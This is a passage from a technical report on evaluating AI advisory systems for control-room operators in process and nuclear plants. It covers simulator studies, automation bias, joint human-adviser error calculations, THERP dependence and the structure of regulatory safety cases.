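|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

This design lets an assessor separate the effect of the AI adviser from the effects of better alarms and on-screen procedures. If the researchers had compared only groups 1 and 4, they might have credited the adviser with the effect of all three improvements.

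The first two scenarios involved a methanol tank that needs a steady supply of nitrogen to keep up its pressure as a pump removes the liquid. If the pressure falls too far, the tank can implode. In scenario 1, the automatic control failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power while waiting for it.

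Scenario 3 was harder. A cooling control failed, and nobody could repair it from the control room. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood and call a supervisor, who sent out a field operator.

### How the adviser chooses an action

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the adviser that group 4 used. It is based on a dynamic influence diagram, a model that uses probabilities to connect plant readings, possible faults, decisions and their consequences. The model is "dynamic" because it repeats this calculation over time, here in ten one-minute steps, so it can forecast the next ten minutes. The researchers based most of the model on the plant's physical equations.

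The adviser first checks whether the readings make sense together. It compares how often they would coincide if they were unrelated with how often the model expects to see them together:

conflict = log [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) / P(both readings)]

For example, say the automatic control is on 95 percent of the time and nitrogen flow is low 5 percent of the time. If the two conditions were unrelated, they would coincide 4.75 percent of the time. In the model, they coincide only 0.5 percent of the time, because the automatic control normally keeps the flow up. The conflict is log(0.0475/0.005), or about 2.3. Any value above zero indicates a possible fault.

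The adviser then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If a failed control has a probability of 0.5 percent, and all three conditions occur together 0.45 percent of the time, the result is:

log [(0.95 × 0.05 × 0.005) / 0.0045] ≈ −2.9

The value is now below zero, so the fault explains the odd combination and the adviser reports it. These probabilities are invented, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same method.

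The adviser recommends the action with the lowest expected cost, which it calculates by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a destroyed tank costs $1 million, a 20 percent chance of losing it has an expected cost of $200,000. An action that reduces the chance to 1 percent lowers the expected cost to $10,000.

The influence diagram can recommend only a range of settings, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good results), proposes an exact value, which was 5.6 in scenario 1. The adviser uses this value only if it is within the recommended range. This check limits the damage the less transparent program can do, but it offers no protection if the range is wrong.

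An engineer can and should check much of the model against the plant's equations. In explaining the tank pressure, Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius, evidently meaning 298 kelvin (about 25 °C), and the molecular mass of methanol as 28, which is the figure for nitrogen. The printed equation is correct for nitrogen at 25 °C, but an engineer who copied the explanation into another plant's model could introduce two errors.

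### Faster responses in two scenarios

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the adviser with 23 who had only the on-screen procedures. They don't explain why these numbers differ from the equal groups of 23 in the other papers. Their timing analysis used 21 people from each group. "First action" below is the time until the participant switched the relevant control to manual, and "main response" is the time until the participant took the action the scenario required. All times are averages in seconds.

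| Scenario | First action, procedures only | First action, with adviser | Main response, procedures only | Main response, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Cooling control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The adviser's users were faster in every comparison, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first action in scenarios 1 and 2 and the main response in scenario 2. On the overall measure of performance, which was also based mainly on time, they did clearly better in scenario 1, and the result for scenario 2 was borderline. That measure showed no detectable difference in scenario 3, the alarm flood, where operators most need help.

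Like EGIS, the adviser shortens the task. A normal procedure includes troubleshooting and monitoring, while the adviser lists only the actions it identifies as necessary. In scenario 1, one of its first suggestions was to switch the valve to manual, so a short time to first action could mean either that a participant understood the fault quickly or that they simply followed the advice.

The averages also hide large differences between people. In scenario 1, the standard deviation of the time to the first action was 131 seconds with the adviser and 46 seconds without it. Since 131 seconds is larger than the adviser group's average of 107 seconds, most people in that group probably reacted very quickly while a few took several minutes. A plant would need to know why those few were slow.

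### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but the evidence for this is weak. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. The overall NASA-TLX score and the other five scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and self-rated performance) didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the six scales were independent and the adviser had no effect, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would show a significant difference.

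Operators who used the adviser also had a somewhat lower heart rate, but the difference was borderline in one statistical test and not significant in another. The result came from only 31 people, and the researchers didn't account for normal differences between individuals.

Situation awareness, by contrast, seemed worse with the adviser. The researchers measured it with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which someone asks participants during the scenario what is happening, what to do next and what will follow. The group with the adviser scored significantly lower overall and on two of the three parts, monitoring and intervention. Scores on SART, which participants filled in afterwards, did not differ significantly between the groups.

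Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the adviser, while those who worked through the full procedure took longer but understood the situation better. They recommend using the adviser mainly when time is too short for the normal procedure. Their explanation fits the SPAM scores, but the groups also differed in another way that could have affected those scores.

According to Amazu and colleagues, the AI group got its SPAM questions right after specific actions, while the other three groups got theirs mainly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. A person who has just changed a valve setting may still be watching the result and give a poor answer. To find out whether the adviser itself reduces awareness, researchers would have to ask every group the same questions at the same points in the scenario.

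### When participants ignored the adviser

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many members of the AI group hardly relied on the adviser, preferring the on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when they realised they were short of time. Several didn't immediately notice its suggestions. Others skipped important steps while following them and failed to solve the problem.

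Some participants tried to follow the adviser and the procedure together. The two gave much the same information in different forms, but participants sometimes thought they conflicted, and then tended to lose trust in the adviser and stop using it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having an adviser available, which may differ from the effect of following one.

These observations also make overreliance a less convincing explanation for the lower awareness scores. Participants may have lost track of the plant because they were comparing two sets of instructions. A plant could test this by recording which source each person was using when they answered the questions. If awareness is low mainly among people who switch between sources, the solution is to combine the sources on one display rather than to tell operators to trust the adviser less.

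The researchers also saw problems unrelated to AI. Without prioritised alarms, some members of group 1 chose the wrong procedure and had to start again. The group also responded more slowly than the others and opened more plant displays than it needed. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. Prioritising the alarms and changing the colour of a button would cost less than installing an AI adviser, so a plant should make these changes before measuring what the adviser adds.

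### Predicting a correct alarm response

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) reused the data from all 92 participants to find out whether an operator's actions during an alarm could predict success or failure. Eye trackers and caps that measure brain activity can be too intrusive for daily work, but a plant's control system can already record what an operator does on the screens.

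The researchers used the simulator's records to measure reaction and response times and to count the procedures opened, plant displays opened, alarms acknowledged and alarms silenced. They selected the most useful measures with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from several measures. They put these into a Bayesian network, a probability model that can still make a prediction when some data are missing. They report that some of the measures predicted the outcome.

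A plant could use such a model to detect when an operator is struggling and offer help early. But some of the measures are closely tied to the outcome they are meant to predict. An operator who adjusts the nitrogen flow late will usually restore the pressure late, so a long response time may indicate a failure only when little time remains to prevent it. Measures available in the first minute would be more useful.

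Other measures are ambiguous. An operator who opens five displays may be lost or may be checking the adviser's diagnosis against other readings. A model trained on students could flag an experienced operator's careful checking as confusion. Before using such a model, a plant would have to test it on its own operators. As with samples from one accident, each participant's three runs must also all go in either the training data or the test data.

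### The Halden studies of automation

Laboratory studies often find that as software takes over more of a task, people perform better while it works, but lose track of the situation and cope worse when it fails. Many of these studies tested people with little training on simplified tasks.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested whether this pattern holds in realistic nuclear control room work, using the Halden project's facilities. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that licensed operators did not show the expected trade-off. Licensed crews know the plant well and share tasks, which may help them stay aware of its condition when software does more of the work.

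Transparency is how clearly a system shows what it is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) reported that transparency could improve the performance of licensed operators, but that the benefit depended on the design. More information is therefore not always better, and an assessor should test the particular display the plant intends to use.

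One realistic study found no trade-off, but one may still exist, because small experiments often miss real effects. If two groups of eight people differ by half a standard deviation, a standard statistical test has only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the difference. The formaldehyde comparison, with 23 and 25 people, would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The Halden results are a good reason not to assume that licensed operators will lose awareness as students might, but a plant still has to measure its own operators' awareness.

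### Students, licensed operators and wrong advice

| Experiment | Participants | Speed with more support | Errors or performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPMA-II | 16 licensed operators | Slower first response in accidents | Fewer errors in one of two accidents | Not measured |
| EGIS | 17 students | Much faster | Fewer errors, but too few to be sure | Better on two SART ratings |
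| Idaho | 27 people, mostly interns | No clear difference | Fewest reactor trips with Type 2 | Type 2 better than Type 3 in start-up |
| Formaldehyde adviser | 48 people, mostly students | Faster in two of three scenarios | Better in one scenario, borderline in another | Lower on SPAM, no difference on SART |

The licensed operators in the COPMA-II study responded more slowly with the new system, while the students in the EGIS and formaldehyde experiments responded faster. Experience may explain part of this difference, because the operators had years of practice with their paper procedures and the students were new to both kinds of support. The systems also differed greatly. COPMA-II ran on slow computers and mainly displayed the procedure steps, while EGIS and the formaldehyde adviser did part of the diagnosis.

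Student results can still be useful. Hall and colleagues cite research on the Rancor simulator in which findings from students applied well to licensed operators. Students are also easier to recruit in the numbers needed for statistical analysis. But experiments with students can't show whether a new system disrupts skills that only experienced crews have, such as looking ahead in a procedure or noticing that a diagnosis doesn't fit the plant's history.

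None of the four experiments in the table included a group that received persistently wrong advice. The experiment with the formaldehyde adviser came closest. In scenario 2, the adviser first identified the automatic control as the cause and corrected this after about ten seconds, when many participants had probably not yet acted. In scenario 3, its first recommendation also failed to solve the problem, but its next was to call the supervisor.

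This omission could change the conclusion about every measure in the table. When the adviser is always right, a participant who follows its advice without looking at the plant is fastest, makes the fewest errors and has little work to do. If the adviser then diagnosed a tube leak in the wrong steam generator, the same participant would isolate that generator just as quickly. Rotating right, missing and wrong advice, as suggested for validation tests, would help researchers distinguish useful trust from automation bias if they also recorded what licensed crews check and how long they take to recover.

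## Estimating the reliability of operator and system together

People often defend an imperfect adviser by saying that a trained person checks its advice. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5 times in 100, and an operator working alone makes a mistake 10 times in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 5 wrong actions in 1,000 resulting from wrong advice, but this assumes that wrong advice does not make the operator more likely to make a mistake.

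That multiplication is valid only if the operator's mistakes are independent of the adviser's. In a control room, the operator sees the advice before deciding and often relies on the same sensors as the adviser. To estimate how reliable the pair is, an assessor needs to know how often operators follow wrong advice. The experiments with operators described earlier did not measure this.

### Two forms of automation bias

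*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on AI tools for people who review nuclear safety documents, divides the errors of automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong automated advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. If a tube leaks in steam generator A but the system identifies generator B, a crew that isolates B despite high radiation on A's steam line makes an error of commission. If the system gives no warning and the crew therefore overlooks a slowly rising level in A, the crew makes an error of omission.

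Most of the figures Stein collected come from medicine. Clinicians who first answered alone and then consulted an automated aid changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one experiment, trainee doctors interpreted 57 percent of heart traces correctly without an aid and 48 percent with an aid that the researchers deliberately made inaccurate.

A large randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states found that accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If a fifth of the advice were biased, the loss would cancel out a 2.9-point gain, since 0.8 × 2.9 and 0.2 × 11.3 are both about 2.3.

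In simulators, some airline pilots also shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. An operator's assurance that they would always check is therefore poor evidence to an assessor that they will.

A second crew member may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. According to Stein, expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that licensed crews are immune, though the percentages for doctors may not apply to a crew that follows written procedures.

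### The joint error formula

The probability that an operator with an adviser makes an error has two parts, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

P(error) = P(advice right) × P(error given right advice) + P(advice wrong) × P(following wrong advice)

For illustration, suppose the advice is right 95 percent of the time. Operators still make an error 2 percent of the time when it is right, and follow it 60 percent of the time when it is wrong:

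0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049

If the same operators make an error 10 percent of the time without the adviser, the adviser roughly halves their errors. Wrong advice is only 5 percent of the total but accounts for more than half of the remaining errors. The wrong-advice term is 0.030, six times the 0.005 from the simple multiplication.

The adviser stops being useful when the error probability with it equals the unaided one. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, the break-even point is:

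(1 − w) × 0.02 + w × 0.6 = 0.10

0.02 + 0.58w = 0.10

w ≈ 0.14

An adviser that is wrong more than about 14 percent of the time would therefore do more harm than good. This limit depends heavily on the operators, as the illustrative figures in the next table show.

| Case | Error probability with the adviser | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 0.049 | 14% |
| Operators follow wrong advice 90% of the time | 0.064 | 9% |
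| Operators follow wrong advice 30% of the time | 0.034 | 29% |
| Unaided operators make an error only 4% of the time | 0.049 | 3% |

In the last case, the adviser raises the error probability from 0.04 to 0.049. A system that helps inexperienced staff could therefore make a very good crew worse, so the plant needs to measure its own crews' unaided performance as well as the software's accuracy.

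The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then acts correctly. If such operators make an error 10 percent of the time, the 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 and the result rises slightly, to 0.051. The assessor should also count a missed fault as wrong advice, or the formula will leave out errors of omission.

An adviser that reduces errors on average can also increase them in some types of event. Suppose its advice is wrong only when a gauge has failed, which happens in one event in 20. Crews might make an error in 30 percent of those events without the adviser and 60 percent with it, even though the adviser halves errors overall. The assessor should therefore apply the formula separately to each important type of event.

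### Loss of practice

The figures in the formula can change after installation even if the software doesn't. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a reliable system because their checks almost never find anything. An adviser that makes 200 recommendations a year and is right 99.9 percent of the time would be wrong about once in five years, so some operators would never have seen it fail.

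Greater accuracy can still reduce errors even if operators come to follow more of the system's wrong advice. If the illustrative adviser's accuracy rose from 95 to 99 percent and operators came to follow 90 percent of its wrong advice, the error probability would fall from 0.049 to about 0.029. The same change in operator behavior without the gain in accuracy would raise the error probability to 0.064.

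Operators may also lose the skill to manage without the adviser. Morrow and Hughes Green of the NRC, in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), name retaining skills as a challenge when operators seldom perform critical actions by hand. Bye asks whether people who have only monitored and reviewed will be able to step in. None of these writers says how fast diagnostic skill fades, so a plant would have to measure it, for example by running similar simulator exercises without the adviser every year. If the unaided error probability rose from 0.10 to 0.20 over several years, the adviser would look twice as valuable even though the crew would be twice as likely to err whenever the adviser was out of service.

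### Human reliability analysis and THERP

Nuclear plants already estimate operators' errors through human reliability analysis and use the results to calculate how often accidents would occur. The analyst lists the actions that matter, such as isolating a leaking steam generator in time, and splits each into smaller tasks. Each task gets a human error probability, the estimated chance that an operator or crew fails to do it correctly when required. The analyst adjusts this probability for conditions such as stress and training, then combines the tasks in a tree of successes and failures.

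One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. In its tables, a skilled operator misreads an analogue indicator 3 times in 1,000 during a step-by-step task with a normal workload, and 15 times in 1,000 under heavy load in a fast-changing situation. A novice under heavy load misreads it 30 times in 1,000.

THERP also covers dependence, in which failing one task makes failing the next more likely. It has five levels. If k is the probability of failing the second task by itself, these formulas give the probability of failing it after failing the first:

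| Dependence | Formula | If k = 0.1 | If k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one operator makes an error 1 time in 10, and a second operator who checks the work misses 1 error in 10. If the two are independent, an error gets past both 1 time in 100. Under high dependence, the checker's error probability rises to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and the probability that an error gets past both is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. The checker then catches 45% of errors instead of 90%. The last column shows that even low dependence limits the benefit, because a checker who would be nearly perfect if independent still misses about 1 error in 20.

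An analyst could treat the adviser as the first person and the operator as the checker. With high dependence, the probability of wrong advice leading to a wrong action would be 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, close to the 0.030 in the joint formula. This is only an analogy, because the handbook gives the formulas for tasks that people perform.

The formulas also have a weak foundation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its dependency levels and that it recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

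Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of students who started up a simulated reactor. All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a) × k, where a is the degree of dependence. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to an a of 5, 14 and 50 percent. If people fail the second task in a share c of the cases in which they failed the first, then:

a = (c − k) / (1 − k)

For one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the first step and one of those five also failed the second, so c is 0.2. With k set at 0.001, a is about 20 percent. Across the eight pairs that Yang and Park list, a ranges from 20 to 100 percent, which suggests that dependence can be much stronger than the "low" level.

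The estimates are fragile, however, because each depends on one or two students who failed both steps. Yang and Park also took k from another method instead of measuring it, and its value of 0.001 is probably far too low for students who failed some steps a quarter or a third of the time. If students would fail the second step in the example 20 percent of the time anyway, the same data would show no dependence. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

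### When a check is independent

Analysts also need a reason to choose one level of dependence over another. SPAR-H is a simplified method that borrows THERP's five levels. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) traces dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. On this view, an operator who misdiagnoses the accident is probably more likely to fail the next action, until new information corrects the diagnosis, while one who understands the accident but presses the wrong button is not.

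Whaley and Kelly use an example from a pressurised water reactor that was shut down. A relief valve opened and stayed open, and about 2,000 gallons (7,600 litres) of cooling water drained away. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, and the NRC then studied what might have happened if they had missed it. Whaley and Kelly judged that failing to notice the falling level would not make a later failure to inject water more likely. They reasoned that the pumps would have started to draw in vapour and set off alarms, so the crew would have had to reassess the situation.

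An advisory system that uses the same faulty level gauge as the crew gives them no independent evidence. Its explanation may even strengthen their mistaken understanding of the plant's state, whereas an alarm on the pumps could correct it.

Whaley and Kelly warn analysts against assuming dependence just because two human failures appear in the same accident sequence. They regard independence as normal for whole actions, whereas THERP, which deals with single steps such as turning a switch, treats dependence as normal. An operator's check of a diagnosis on the screen where it appears, with the same readings and within a minute or so, seems closer to THERP's case, so it is reasonable to assume high dependence for that check until tests support a lower level.

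In IDHEAS-G (2021), a newer NRC method, the analyst works out how failing the first action changes the conditions for later ones. This suits an advisory system better than choosing among five fixed levels of dependence, because wrong advice can delay the crew and send it to the wrong display, as well as suggest the wrong fault.

### A Bayesian-network estimate from Korea

Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, made one of the most detailed estimates of an advisory system's effect in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*. They modelled a broken steam generator tube in a pressurised water reactor whose pressuriser pressure sensors had all failed. Simulator runs showed that the reactor would not trip automatically, so the operator had to trip it by hand and isolate the leaking generator.

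Their model is a Bayesian network, which they built as follows:

1. They allowed four plant states, which were normal operation, a coolant leak, a broken steam generator tube and a broken steam line. Before any reading, each accident had a probability of 0.0001.
2. They linked these states to 15 indicators, each of which could rise, fall or stay the same. Each sensor had a 0.001 chance of having failed.
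3. They assumed that the operator updates the probability of each state from the readings by Bayes' rule. A state becomes more likely if it predicts the observed readings better than the others do.
4. They added the chances of misreading an indicator, leaving out a procedure step and using the wrong switch.
5. They added four aids, namely digital indicators, a fault diagnosis system, a computerised procedure with a check-off list, and a system that questions unsuitable actions.
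6. They calculated how often the operator would fail each task, with different combinations of aids.

For the fault diagnosis system, they used their own version of a joint formula:

P(correct diagnosis) = P(operator right) × [P(system right) + P(system wrong) × q] + P(operator wrong) × P(system right) × r

Here q is the chance that an operator who was right keeps to the diagnosis when the system is wrong, and r is the chance that an operator who was wrong accepts the system's correct diagnosis. Few of the model's inputs came from data:

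| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an indicator, omitting a step, using the wrong switch | 0.001 to 0.03 | THERP handbook |
| Sensor failure | 0.001 | Assumed |
| Reliability of the fault diagnosis and action-checking systems | 95, 99 or 99.9% | Assumed |
| q and r | 50% for skilled operators, 30% for novices | Assumed |
| Operator heeds a warning about a wrong action | 70% for skilled operators, 50% for novices | Assumed |

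The handbook values combine data with expert judgement, and none of the inputs came from observing an operator using any of the four aids. The results below show the chance of failing each task.

| Operator and task | No aids | All aids, 99.9% reliable | All aids, 99% reliable | All aids, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, trip the reactor | 1.74% | 0.50% | 0.95% | 1.95% |
| Novice, trip the reactor | 2.33% | 0.70% | 1.33% | 2.72% |
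| Skilled, isolate the generator | 2.28% | 0.67% | 1.12% | 2.12% |
| Novice, isolate the generator | 2.90% | 1.04% | 1.66% | 3.06% |

The aids cut failures by 64 to 71 percent when they were 99.9 percent reliable, but made three of the four results worse when they were 95 percent reliable. This is because, under the formula, when q and r are both 50 percent, the fault diagnosis system improves the diagnosis only if it is wrong less often than the operator. The model's skilled operator misdiagnosed the fault only about 0.75 percent of the time with analogue indicators, so the system would have to be right more than 99.25 percent of the time.

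Lee and colleagues give total failure rates of 1.95 and 2.12 percent, which are too low for their stated inputs. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and a skilled operator resists half of its errors, about 2.5 percent of cases should end in a wrong diagnosis for that reason alone. A system that is 95 percent reliable may therefore do more harm than their table suggests.

They also concluded that the aids help more in combination than separately. For a skilled operator tripping the reactor, the separate benefits of the digital indicators, fault diagnosis and computerised procedure added up to 1.00 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for the three together. But the check-off list should prevent failures in about 0.7 percent of cases. It did so when added to the other aids, but prevented only half as many by itself. Lee and colleagues don't explain this difference. If the list's benefit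 were 0.7 points in both cases, the separate benefits would add up to 1.34, and the combined advantage would disappear.

Lee and colleagues describe the model as a feasibility study that needs experiments to support it, and it covers one operator instead of a crew. It is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting a plant's error rate. The most important are q, r and the reliability of the fault diagnosis system, and Lee and colleagues assumed the values of all three.

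### The error path that advice adds

An analyst might account for a new adviser simply by lowering the existing human error probability, but this would leave out errors that happen only because of the advice. In the illustrative case, situations where the advice is right contribute 0.019 to the error probability, down from 0.095 without the adviser, and situations where it is wrong contribute 0.030, up from 0.005. The total falls from 0.100 to 0.049, but an analyst who counted only the benefit would estimate 0.024.

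The added errors may also have worse consequences. An unaided crew that is unsure of the diagnosis may isolate the leaking generator late, while a crew that trusts wrong advice may quickly isolate a healthy one and leave the leak open. Analysts who use a single figure for "operator error" treat both outcomes as equal.

Specialists disagree about how well existing methods can estimate the reliability of operator and system together. Xiao and colleagues argue that early methods such as THERP were made for analogue control rooms and that current ones still fall short with digital screens. Morrow and Hughes Green list new errors that operators can make with digital systems, including confusion about which mode a system is in, acting on the wrong reactor unit and missing a sign on a crowded display.

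Bye accepts that automation can create failure modes that human reliability analysis has to include, but thinks AI may add none beyond those of other automation. He expects methods that start from the operator's role to remain usable. The Korean model partly supports him, because it has a branch for an operator who was right but defers to the system's wrong diagnosis. Finding a probability for that branch is harder. Until plants have measured how often their crews follow wrong advice, they should do the calculation with both a moderate and a very high probability and check whether the system is acceptable in each case.

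### Remedies against over-reliance

Stein recommends that, for conclusions important to safety, a qualified person should form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. This makes the two opinions more nearly independent. With illustrative error rates of 10 percent for the operator and 5 percent for the AI, fully independent errors would mean that both were wrong in only 0.5 percent of events. But only one would be wrong in 14 percent of events, and the crew would have to decide between them. The total error probability would be lower than 0.049 only if crews settled fewer than about 31 percent of those disagreements wrongly.

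Committing to a diagnosis before consulting the aid may not protect operators from wrong advice, since clinicians in the medical studies did this and still changed right answers to wrong ones. It may be better for one operator to diagnose the fault from the instruments while another reads the advice, and for the crew to check any disagreement against another instrument reading. This takes time, so it suits a slow leak better than an accident that needs action within a minute.

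**Displayed evidence and confidence.** Explanations did little to reduce the harm from biased advice in the study of US clinicians. The advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people used an aid poorly, mostly by giving it too little weight, even though it stated how certain it was of each answer. They also worked less efficiently with the aid than pairs of people did together.

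People can therefore rely too little on an aid as well as too much. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85 and 96 percent reliable improved people's performance in a similar task, although earlier studies had found that people with such aids fell well short of the best possible result. A plant should still display the evidence, because operators can't check advice without it, but shouldn't assume a lower error probability just because the evidence is displayed.

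The argument is stronger for giving the crew a reading that the adviser doesn't use, such as a second level gauge or a radiation monitor on each steam line. According to Whaley and Kelly, new information is the most likely thing to correct a mistaken diagnosis, and a separate sensor can provide it even when the adviser's own sensor has failed. Yang and Park's data slightly support this, since dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different areas of the screens. But none of these sources tested separate instruments against wrong advice. The crew also has to look at the second reading, so the procedure should name the instrument to check before any action that would be hard to reverse.

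**Practice with wrong advice.** In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this remedy on 24 people who ran a simulated process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some of them experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later made fewer errors of omission but was just as likely as the second to follow a wrong diagnosis.

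The result suggests that crews need to practise with the particular type of failure the training is meant to guard against. People who experienced missed alarms learned to watch for them, but not to question a diagnosis. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that experiencing failures of a fault-finding aid strongly affected people. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, conclude that training can't prevent automation bias. Stein reports that aviation training with deliberate failures reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

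Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", an adviser that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This could be useful on a simulator, but in a working plant it would mean deliberately giving operators wrong advice, and they might then ignore the adviser altogether.

Simulator sessions with wrong advice would also provide the figure missing from the joint formula, the probability that a crew follows wrong advice. If crews followed it in 18 of 30 independent trials, the estimate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 78 percent. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the joint error probability would be between 0.040 and 0.058. Thirty trials would be enough to show that this adviser improves on an unaided error probability of 0.10, but not on one of 0.05.

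## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

After testing, a plant has many separate results, such as rule comparisons, fault tests, simulator sessions and an estimate of how often the crew and the system fail together. A safety case combines them into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A reader who had no part in the project should be able to follow the argument and find its weakest step.

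### Claims, arguments and evidence

Nuclear safety cases commonly consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the adviser detects large leaks". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used this structure in two trial cases, described in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). One concerned software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other, software that characterises and sorts nuclear waste. In both, regulators and plant owners discussed three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them. ONR notes that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

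The same claims suit the leaking tank. Suppose a plant wants to show a leak adviser's output beside the existing alarms, during normal operation only, to help operators find leaks of 3 kilograms a second or more. This outline is invented for illustration:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways the adviser could do harm | A hazard study of wrong, late and missing advice | Operators took part, and the study covers every action the adviser can recommend | Staff use the adviser during start-up, when the flow meters are inaccurate |
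| The adviser detects leaks of this size within five minutes | 59 simulated leaks, all detected in time | The simulated leaks vary in size and position as real ones would | A real leak also disturbs a meter that the simulation treats as sound |
| The pump stays protected when the advice is wrong | Simulator sessions with wrong advice, and a test of the pump's automatic trip | The low-level alarm and the trip work without the adviser | Operators disable the trip because the adviser shows no leak |
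| These claims stay true in service | Drift checks, change records and exercises without the adviser | Each one covers a known way for performance to decline | Someone changes the plant without telling the adviser's owner |

A run of 59 detections without a miss supports a detection rate of at least 95 percent by the zero-failure formula, but only for simulated leaks. Extending that result to the real tank is the step in the argument that a reviewer should question hardest. The plant could strengthen this step by opening a drain valve to release 3 kilograms of water a second for a few minutes. Ten such tests would probably add more to the case than another hundred simulated leaks.

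The safety case must also compare the adviser with other ways to reduce the risk. British law requires nuclear operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and ONR wants the comparison to cover the system's whole life. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) reports a recommendation from an earlier British trial to state the benefits of AI clearly against those of traditional technology. For a simple water tank, a second level gauge with its own alarm might give more protection for less money.

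ONR's waste-sorting case relied on other equipment to make up for a weak AI component. The software detected about 80 percent of the items it was looking for, while the existing manual process had sent none to the wrong waste stream. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, would check the radioactivity of each item the software identified. The plant could then base much of its safety claim on the detector. It would still have to address the items the software missed, because the detector would not check them.

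### RegLab and the missing evidence

The International RegLab Project, coordinated by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), is a regulatory sandbox in which participants discuss a realistic but hypothetical use of a new technology. In its first exercise, regulators, plant operators and suppliers worked through a mock case for a monitoring system. Taking part is not a shortcut to approval, and regulators do not endorse the technology (NEA, *International RegLab Project*). The project grew out of the British trial and a 2024 international pilot on AI for planning maintenance and writing safety documents (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*).

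At the main workshop, held in Toronto in October 2025, about 30 people from seven countries considered AI that monitors live data from many sensors for behaviour that differs from normal operation. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for this anomaly detector: to find plant faults early, to manage the plant's changing risk, to schedule maintenance according to risk, and to justify operating closer to the plant's limits.

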